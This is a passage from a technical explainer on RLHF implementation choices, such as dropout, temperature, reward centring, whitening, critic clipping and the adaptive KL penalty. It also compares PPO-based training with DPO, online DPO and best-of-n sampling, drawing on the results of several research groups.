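Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Ziegler and colleagues turned it off when training the policy, and both reproductions do the same. With dropout on, the network gives a different probability to the same token on each pass. If a token's log-probability rises by 0.2 between two passes, its importance ratio is 1.22 before any update to the policy, which exceeds PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2. Dropout also adds noise to the log-ratios in the KL penalty.

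The theory assumes that the probabilities used in training come from the policy that wrote the response, or that a ratio corrects for the difference. The probabilities must therefore be consistent, and turning dropout off is the simplest way to achieve this. The 2024 code also turns dropout off for supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling, but this argument doesn't apply there because those stages don't use importance ratios.

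The same requirement applies to sampling temperature, the number by which the code divides the logits before choosing a token. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for most tasks and 0.5 for news summaries to improve the quality of the samples. They built the temperature into the starting model, so the policy and the reference model both included it.

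Suppose a model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.7, these become about 0.88 and 0.12. If the code samples at 0.7 but computes gradients from the original probabilities, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Its average is

$$0.88\times0.2-0.12\times0.8=0.08,$$

when the baseline identity says it should be zero. A reward of 1 for every response would then keep making A more common, although A is no better than B. When Huang and colleagues left out the temperature scaling in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

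Using the same temperature throughout is *required*, but the value 0.7 is an *artefact*. A temperature of 0.7 also changes the optimum, because it sharpens the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues had moved to a temperature of 1 by 2022, while the 2024 reproduction kept 0.7.

### Unfinished responses and centred scores

A reward model produces an output at every token, but in the 2024 reproduction the loss trains only the output at the end-of-text token. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the outputs shown for earlier tokens ranged from −7.04 to 0.24, and the final output was 0.65. Reading the score at the token used in the loss is therefore *required*, although another token could serve as the end marker.

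A response that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token has no valid score, so the code gives it −1. This also discourages the policy from writing past the limit. The rule began in the 2019 style tasks, where Ziegler and colleagues wanted to make comparisons easier for human raters by showing them complete sentences. They cut each continuation at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 and gave −1 to any continuation without one in that range.

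A model can also fail to stop because of how its training data is padded. Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding, and supervised training ignores padding, so the model never learns to end its answers. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token.

Centring shifts the scores so that human-written answers average zero. The shift is harmless when it applies to every response, but unfinished responses get a fixed −1, which doesn't move with the other scores.

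Suppose finished summaries average 4.8 before centring. The policy can write a longer summary that scores 0.5 more but has a 10% chance of hitting the limit.

| | Usual summary | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|
| Without centring | 4.8 | 0.9 × 5.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.67 |
| With centring | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 |

The risk is worth taking only with centring. Centring alone is an *estimator choice*, but combining it with a fixed score for unfinished responses changes the optimum.

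The 4.8 is realistic, because it is the average score that the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models in the 2024 reproduction gave validation summaries, apparently before centring. The 2.8-billion-parameter models averaged 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. A model one standard deviation below that would average about −1.5, so without centring, an unfinished summary would score better than a typical finished one.

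Centring the reward on human-written summaries doesn't fully solve this, because the starting policy may write much worse ones. Huang and colleagues show two summaries from their smallest supervised model, which the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored at −3.4 and −4.0. On those prompts, a policy trained against that reward model would initially score higher by leaving its summaries unfinished.

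In the 2019 system, a reward of −1 put an unfinished response one standard deviation below the average, because Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward so that the starting language model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Stiennon and colleagues instead centred the reward so that human-written summaries averaged 0, and they don't mention rescaling it. If they kept the −1, as Huang and colleagues suspect, it no longer meant one standard deviation below the average. The fixed −1 is therefore an *artefact*, even though a system with a length limit needs some rule for unfinished responses.

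### Reward whitening and response length

Whitening normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. OpenAI's code whitens the rewards in each minibatch but then adds the mean back. Write *m* for the mean reward per token and *s* for the standard deviation. The new reward for each token is

$$r'=\frac{r-m}{s}+m=\frac{r}{s}+m\Big(1-\frac1s\Big).$$

These rewards already include the KL penalty, so dividing by *s* doesn't change the balance between the penalty and the score. The second term is a constant added to every token's reward. With a discount factor of 1, a response of *T* tokens accumulates it *T* times, which favours longer responses if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

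For example, suppose each response in a minibatch has 40 tokens and scores 2, with no KL penalty. Only the last token of each response has a nonzero reward, so *m* is 0.05 and *s* is about 0.31. The score becomes 6.4, and every token also receives −0.16. Ten more tokens would lower a response's total reward by 1.6, equivalent to 0.5 points of the original score. If the responses scored −2 instead, every token would receive +0.16, and longer responses would receive more total reward.

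The constant was harmless in the 2019 style tasks because the code always generated 24 tokens, so it added the same total to every response. It matters when responses vary in length and the code excludes the padding. The invariances described earlier allow a different constant for each prompt, but not one added to every token.

Huang and colleagues found that whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. Among summaries of similar relative length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the shorter length seems to account for most of the drop in win rate. The arithmetic implies shorter summaries if *s* is below 1 and the average reward is positive, which is plausible once training has raised scores above those of the human-written summaries. But they didn't test this explanation, and whitening also changes the scale of the returns the critic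 has to predict.

Leaving out the final step wouldn't help, because subtracting the mean also adds a constant (−*m*/*s*) to each token. Dividing without any shift would remove the incentive, and according to Engstrom and colleagues, the reward scaling in the Baselines code did this. The shift is therefore an artefact. The code also whitens the advantages across the batch, which has much the same effect as changing the learning rate.

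### The critic's starting point and clipping

In the 2019 system, the policy and critic shared a network. Stiennon and colleagues found that using separate networks gave clearly higher reward. They explain that this stops the critic's updates from damaging the policy early in training. Separate networks do use more memory.

With separate networks, they could also start the critic as a copy of the reward model. The copy's outputs reflect the quality of complete summaries fairly well but are unreliable partway through. In the example that ended with a score of 0.65, the reward model's first output was −4.87, so a critic that started with that value would underestimate the final score by more than 5 points. Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite earlier work in which this starting point improved the first gradients and reduced drift.

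When λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so its initialisation is an *estimator choice*. Stiennon and colleagues and the 2024 reproduction both used λ = 0.95, where the critic's early errors also bias the gradient.

Initializing the critic from the reward model influenced which reward model Ouyang and colleagues used. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach lower validation loss, but they needed much more computing power, and their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for critics. The InstructGPT runs therefore used one 6-billion-parameter reward model, and critics of the same size, for policies of every size. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model had produced equally strong policies.

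PPO code usually clips the critic's predictions as well as the policy's ratios. If *V* is the new prediction, $V_{\text{old}}$ the prediction before the update and *G* the target, the loss is

$$\max\Big[(V-G)^2,\;\big(\mathrm{clip}(V,V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon)-G\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose the old prediction is 0, the target is 5 and ε is 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 0.2, the clipped error is larger and no longer changes with *V*, so the gradient is zero. The prediction then takes about 25 batches to reach the target, unless a single update jumps well past the limit.

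Trust-region theory limits changes in the policy and gives no reason to clip the critic. The clipping range also has the same units as the reward, so doubling every score makes it twice as restrictive. Clipping the critic is therefore an *artefact*. Ahmadian and colleagues found that removing clipping from both the policy and the critic made no meaningful difference, which suggests the artefact is unimportant.

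### The adaptive penalty coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β after each batch to reach a chosen divergence:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}-1,\;-0.2,\;0.2\Big).$$

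When the divergence is above its target, β rises by at most 2% per batch, so doubling β takes at least 35 batches. The target was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment.

A fixed β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The controller instead adjusts β until the policy's divergence from that model reaches a chosen target. If training converges and β settles, the result is the best policy under *J* for that final β. The controller is therefore *conditional* on wanting a fixed divergence. Its advantage is that doubling every reward doesn't change the final policy, because β doubles too.

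The disadvantage is that the controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, which pushes the policy further from the reference model even if the reward model is already unreliable there. In their main runs, Stiennon and colleagues fixed β at 0.05, and Ouyang and colleagues fixed it at 0.02.

### Mixing in pre-training text

The InstructGPT objective also contains the pre-training term mentioned earlier, which is the average log-probability of pre-training text multiplied by a weight γ (not the discount factor). Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pre-training examples for every reinforcement-learning response, about two million in all. They also mixed 10% pre-training data into the supervised fine-tuning of PPO's starting model, because this helped PPO.

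A stronger KL penalty did not give the same benefit as the pretraining term. Raising the penalty's coefficient, β, lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD, two reading-comprehension tests. Measuring the penalty from the original GPT-3 gave similar results. Some values of γ, the pretraining term's coefficient, reversed the declines on both tests with little loss of reward. The final models still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation, and adding the pretraining term hardly changed labellers' overall preferences.

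The difference may be partly because the KL penalty applies only to the policy's responses to prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage, so it doesn't directly restrict what the policy does with other text. The pre-training term does, since maximising it minimises the KL divergence of the policy from the distribution of pre-training text, with the arguments in the opposite order from the penalty in *J*.

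The pretraining term is *conditional* on wanting to preserve abilities that the reward and the prompts don't cover. That aim is sensible, but the weight of 27.8 was tuned rather than derived.

### What later libraries kept

Some of these choices became defaults for other people's models. An older release of TRL, described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, turned the adaptive penalty on by default, with the same target of 6 and horizon of 10,000 that the 2019 code used for its style tasks. The horizon controls how quickly β changes. A target divergence of 6 nats allows an average of 0.25 nats per token over a 24-token continuation, but only 0.006 over a 1,000-token answer.

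The more recent verl library, which people also use for reasoning models, supports both fixed and adaptive KL coefficients. Its documentation gives a default of 0.001, a fiftieth of the value Stiennon and colleagues used. The example configuration in verl's *Config Explanation* sets the sampling temperature to 1 instead of the earlier 0.7.

Unfinished responses are still treated specially, but in a different way. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the guide to PPO in TRL, recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of any response without an end-of-text token. Its example command sets the penalty to 1 and uses a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, as in the 2024 reproduction.

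Subtracting a penalty removes the interaction with centring, because a shift now affects finished and unfinished responses equally. In the earlier example, the longer summary would be better with or without centring. However, the code now has to score an unfinished response at a token where the loss never trained the reward model. Huang and colleagues found that the reward model's outputs at such tokens are almost always negative, so the real penalty may be much larger than 1, and it varies between responses.

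## Whether the reward model and the reinforcement-learning stage are needed at all

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, much as one would train a classifier. It starts from the same objective *J* as RLHF but has no separate reward model, critic or sampling loop. If DPO reaches the same policy, PPO and everything that supports PPO are optional.

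### Deriving DPO

The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a total, *Z*. Liu, Shi and Sun begin by solving that formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\Big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels from that difference. Substituting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

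$$L(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the best policy at β = 1 had probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Its implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards minus log *Z*.

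Each training step increases the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected response. The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so both can fall as long as the rejected response's reward falls further. The step is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly.

### What the derivation assumes

DPO relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption as the usual reward model. It also relies on a formula for the best of all possible policies, so the network has to be able to represent that policy.

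The comparisons must also determine the policy, and often they don't. Suppose people compare only A and B in the example, and 73% prefer B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, and is lowest when that ratio is 1.36. Probabilities of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10 for A, B and C give this ratio, but so do 0.042, 0.058 and 0.900. The second policy produces C 90% of the time, although nobody rated it. In RLHF, C's probability depends on the score the reward model gives it. The comparisons don't determine that score either, but as long as it is bounded, the KL penalty limits how far it can move the policy. DPO therefore needs better coverage than RLHF.

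Most datasets make the problem worse because they contain only one label for each pair, so every observed preference looks certain. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, whatever the value of β. A reward model can overfit the same labels, but its scores are fixed once its training stops, so the KL penalty in the reinforcement-learning stage keeps its full effect.

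### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised conditions, training through a reward model yields the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. They distinguish a global reward model, which scores a finished response, from a local one, which sums a policy's log-probabilities for the response's tokens. Fitting a local reward model to comparisons is DPO without the reference model.

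Their first theorem replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. It assumes that global and local models can represent exactly the same reward functions and that all optimisation is exact. The proof takes two steps:

- Minimising the same loss over the same set of functions gives the same function, so the fitted global reward equals $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct fitting finds.
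- The best policy for a reward plus an entropy bonus is proportional to the exponential of the reward. Here that is $\hat\pi$ itself, so the reinforcement-learning stage returns the policy that direct fitting had already found.

A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference model, if the policy class contains the unrestricted solutions of both fitting problems.

These theorems hold for any dataset, but they show only that the two methods have the same set of optima. When nobody has rated C, that set contains policies that almost never write C and policies that almost always do. Which policy a training run finds depends on the network and the optimiser, and these can favour different policies in the two methods.

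Sampling new responses doesn't help in this idealised setting either, because a frozen reward model labels them and its information about human preferences comes only from the original comparisons. By the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source. This argument doesn't apply when people label the new responses or a program checks them, because each label then carries new information.

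Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for SPIN, a method that treats a human demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. In a version with a linear loss, the term for the model's samples contributes the average gradient of their log-probability, which is zero by the baseline identity. The expected update is therefore the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

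### The gap between online and offline training

In practice, training on new responses from the policy (online) usually works better than training on a fixed set of comparisons (offline). Training counts as online here even if a frozen reward model labels the responses. The related-work section of *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO did much better when the researchers collected new pairs from the updated model at each iteration.

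Many comparisons set DPO against PPO, which changes the optimiser as well as the data. Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both the offline and online versions. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, and trained the policy and the reward model from the same supervised checkpoint on the same 92,900 comparisons. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both versions used the same learning rate, β and number of updates.

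GPT-4o judged the results on 600 prompts. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly constant when both methods used smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels. A second pass of offline DPO did not produce the same gain.

The two sides still differ in their labels, because human labels are noisy, whereas the top-ranked of 25 summaries always beats the bottom-ranked one. The online loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the two widens, and its optimum isn't the best policy under *J* for that reward model. The same β may restrain the online policy less. However, Swamy and colleagues found that an online round improved their own training objective, which combines the likelihood of the comparisons with a KL penalty, so the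 gain isn't just an artefact of the judge.

They considered five existing explanations for the gap:

| Explanation | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are more informative | A frozen reward model labels them | They add no information about preferences |
| Offline training fails to stay near the reference model | Both versions used the same regulariser | The gap remained |
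| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many prompts for online DPO | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | All comparisons came from one supervised model, with GPT-4o's labels | An online round still improved the offline policy |
| Reward models generalise better to new responses | Global, local and DPO rewards compared directly | True, but global rewards were also better on familiar data |

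The fourth test also gave some support to the first explanation. When the offline comparisons came from the supervised model's own samples, offline DPO did about as well as online DPO starting from that model. Part of the original gap may therefore come from the human comparisons, which involve summaries by many other systems. However, the labels also changed, and GPT-4o was both labeller and judge.

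### Whether judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues prefer a sixth explanation, that a good reward is often a simpler function than the policy that maximises it. They give the example of a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to give the best direction in every cell.

The same difference applies to language models. A global reward model scores a finished summary, while DPO's token probabilities have to reflect how well each unfinished summary is likely to turn out, which depends on both the reward and the reference model. Both approaches can represent the same functions, but the reward is simpler and may be easier to learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning then computes a policy for that reward, so the two-stage method searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while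 DPO searches among all policies.

Three experiments support this account:

- A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one of the same size. A much larger one was no better.
- Online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point when the task was to write two-word summaries, where generating is hardly more complex than judging.
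- Online training brought no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Judging then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it.

The result of the two-word test could also arise because short outputs leave little room for errors to build up. The evidence from dataset size is also inconclusive. The gap should vanish with unlimited comparisons, but it showed no sign of shrinking as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy.

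### Why DPO's implicit reward is less accurate

When Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work, they had already found that DPO's implicit reward predicted held-out preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model did. They trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons in the same order, and the result held at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. The implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses also generally fell together during training, so probability was moving to responses outside the comparisons.

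They suspected three causes. An ordinary reward model's loss applies only at the end-of-text token, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also contains β. A reward model can easily change its score through its output layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

The shared learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ may have put DPO at a disadvantage. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO worked much better with a low rate and used 3 × 10⁻⁷, but their DPO rewards were still less accurate than their global rewards. Dropping the reference model removed only part of the difference.

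Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that implicit rewards are worse because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while making correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times more likely than they were before training. With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05 this factor is 7.4, so a policy that initially produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts could learn to rank every answer correctly and still produce a correct one only about seven times in a billion.

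An experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model never produced a valid route itself, but its implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

This weakens one piece of support for Swamy and colleagues' account, the lower accuracy of implicit rewards, but doesn't refute the account. The theorem shows that a model can judge responses well without being able to write good ones, while Swamy and colleagues' claim is about how many comparisons it takes to learn each skill. Razin and colleagues themselves accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than those trained with RLHF.

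Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. When an explicit reward model learns to prefer a response, it also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which tend to have similar meanings. An implicit reward rises only if particular tokens become more probable. That takes probability away from other tokens that would fit there, including synonyms, so learning to prefer "Yes" can lower the reward of "Sure".

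In a simple test, both kinds of model were trained on a few handwritten answers to prefer those that agree with a statement. Both were perfect on those answers. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The table shows accuracy in more realistic tests, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

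| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | the same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, so explicit rewards don't generalise better in every sense. Razin and colleagues also trained explicit models on the representations of all tokens, and implicit models without a reference model. Neither change explained the gap, which is evidence against the first of Huang and colleagues' suggestions.

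### When the model class or the dataset decides

The equivalence theorems assume that the networks can represent what they need to. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption but still assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. It measures performance by *J*, computed with the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
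|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy network can't** | RLHF is at least as good | either can win |

DPO can do worse than RLHF when the policy network is too weak. In a small example, the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and their true rewards are 0, 5 and −1. The network can only raise or lower the probabilities of B and C together, by the same factor. The average reward of B and C is 0.2, so at β = 1 the best available policy raises their combined probability from 0.50 to 0.55. But C usually loses to A and comes up four times as often as B, so A wins 59% of its comparisons with the two. DPO fits those wins and lowers the combined probability to 0.41. Its policy scores 0.07 on *J*, below the reference model's 0.10, because DPO fits how often B and C win without taking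 account of how much better B is, as RLHF does.

Shi and colleagues prove that a gap can remain even when online DPO uses a sampling scheme designed to make it follow *J*. If neither network is adequate but both can represent the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

They also show that DPO can need more data when both networks are adequate. In their task, a response has two tokens, and only *k* of the first token's *d* features affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. A DPO policy has to choose the first token according to its reward plus the value of whatever may follow, which can depend on all *d* features. With *n* comparisons, the squared error in reward differences is

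$$\text{reward model: about }\frac{k\log d}{n},\qquad\text{DPO: at least about }\frac dn.$$

For *k* = 10, *d* = 1,000 and *n* = 1 million, these rates are 0.00007 for the reward model and 0.001 for DPO, ignoring constants. However, achieving the reward model's rate requires a search for the best small set of features, which takes a lot of computation. For a computationally efficient estimator, Shi and colleagues prove only a bound of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.008 here, which is worse than DPO's rate. Their lower bound for DPO requires *n* to be at least about $d^2$, and in that range the efficient estimator's bound is never better than DPO's. The theorem therefore gives stronger evidence that DPO's target is more complicated than the reward model's, and weaker evidence that ordinary reward-model training exploits the difference.

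Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 matched the main predictions. RLHF beat online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and supplied an exact reward. Online DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit rewards had the advantage as the data became scarcer.

### RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning

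An older argument for the two-stage method comes from research on imitation learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) describes RLHF as online inverse reinforcement learning from an offline dataset. The human data are fixed, but the policy can still train on new text it generates, because the effect of each action is known exactly.

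Sun uses this to explain why RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning. When a policy trained only to imitate good examples makes a mistake, the resulting text may be unlike its training data, which can lead to more mistakes. If its error rate on familiar text is ε, the expected number of mistakes in *T* steps can grow like $T^2\varepsilon$. Training on the states the policy itself reaches can reduce this to $T\varepsilon$. For 1,000 tokens and an error rate of 0.0001, the two figures are 100 and 0.1. The same argument applies to offline DPO, which also trains on a fixed dataset.

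However, the better bound assumes that an expert can supply the right action in every state the policy reaches. A frozen reward model only scores finished responses, and its scores may be wrong on unfamiliar ones. Swamy and colleagues add that learning to recover from mistakes is useful only if recovery is possible, and a language model can't delete a token it has written. This objection is weaker for reasoning models, which often notice an error and correct it later in the same response.

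Swamy and colleagues' explanation builds on an idea from the same field. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued that a reward can describe a task more compactly than a policy can. They assumed a small set of possible rewards, but a reward model for language usually has as many parameters as the policy or nearly as many. Swamy and colleagues therefore have to assume that large networks still need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones.

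### Best-of-*n* and fine-tuning on the best samples

Even with a separate reward model, one can skip reinforcement learning and simply keep the highest-scoring of *n* responses from the reference model (best-of-*n* sampling). If no two responses tie, the KL divergence from the reference model is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't produce exactly the best policy under *J*, but it can come close. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of 16 responses scores 1.77σ above average, at a divergence of 1.84. The best possible policy at that divergence gains 1.92σ, so best-of-*n* achieves 92% of the maximum gain.

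Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 samples for every answer to reach a divergence of 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for one of their tasks. Reinforcement learning reaches that divergence in small steps, since each batch comes from a policy that has already improved, and the trained policy needs only one sample per answer.

Fine-tuning on the best samples also moves the computation into training. Sun names RAFT and RRHF as early methods that rank samples. Their designers proposed them because PPO was unstable and used too much memory. With rewards of 1 and 0, the first update is close to REINFORCE, because fine-tuning on the correct responses averages $\nabla\log\pi$ over them, which equals the policy gradient without a baseline, divided by the success rate.

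If training continues on the same samples, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers. The best penalised policy approaches the same distribution as β approaches zero. For other rewards, weighting each sample from the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ makes π* the target of supervised fine-tuning.

The two approaches still differ when the network can't represent the target policy $\pi^*$. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which penalises the policy for missing good responses, while maximising *J* minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which penalises it for producing bad ones. Dymetman's tiny model showed both effects. Weighting also lets a few samples dominate the update, because at β = 0.05 a response that scores one unit higher gets 485 million times the weight.

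Best-of-*n* is also useful when the goal may change, because developers can replace the reward model without retraining the policy. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues on general economic grounds for applying preferences after training when objectives are uncertain. He finds that building preferences in during training can be better when users find it hard to apply them well themselves.

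### Which parts the objective requires

*J* requires a reward and a reference model, but not a separate network for the reward, because under the Bradley-Terry model the policy's log-ratios can represent it. A separate reward model is therefore *conditional*, needed only if data are limited or the policy network is inadequate. The best evidence for it is that explicit rewards predicted preferences more accurately than the log-ratios did in all three groups' experiments on familiar kinds of text, except for the mathematics tests, where both were nearly perfect. A reward model can do harm if it is weaker than the policy network.

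Given a reward model, reinforcement learning is one of several ways to approximate the optimal policy π*, as long as the trained policy can represent π* and the optimisation succeeds. Weighted fine-tuning has the same target, and best-of-*n* comes close to it. The practical reason to use reinforcement learning is that these alternatives need many samples when π* is far from the reference model.

Whether to train on new samples is a separate choice from which algorithm to use, since online DPO also trains on the policy's own responses. With a frozen reward model, the need for sampling is *conditional* on the limits of the data and the optimiser, because the comparisons already contain all the available information about people's preferences. When a program checks the answers, there are no comparisons to fit until a model has written responses, and each checked response is new data.
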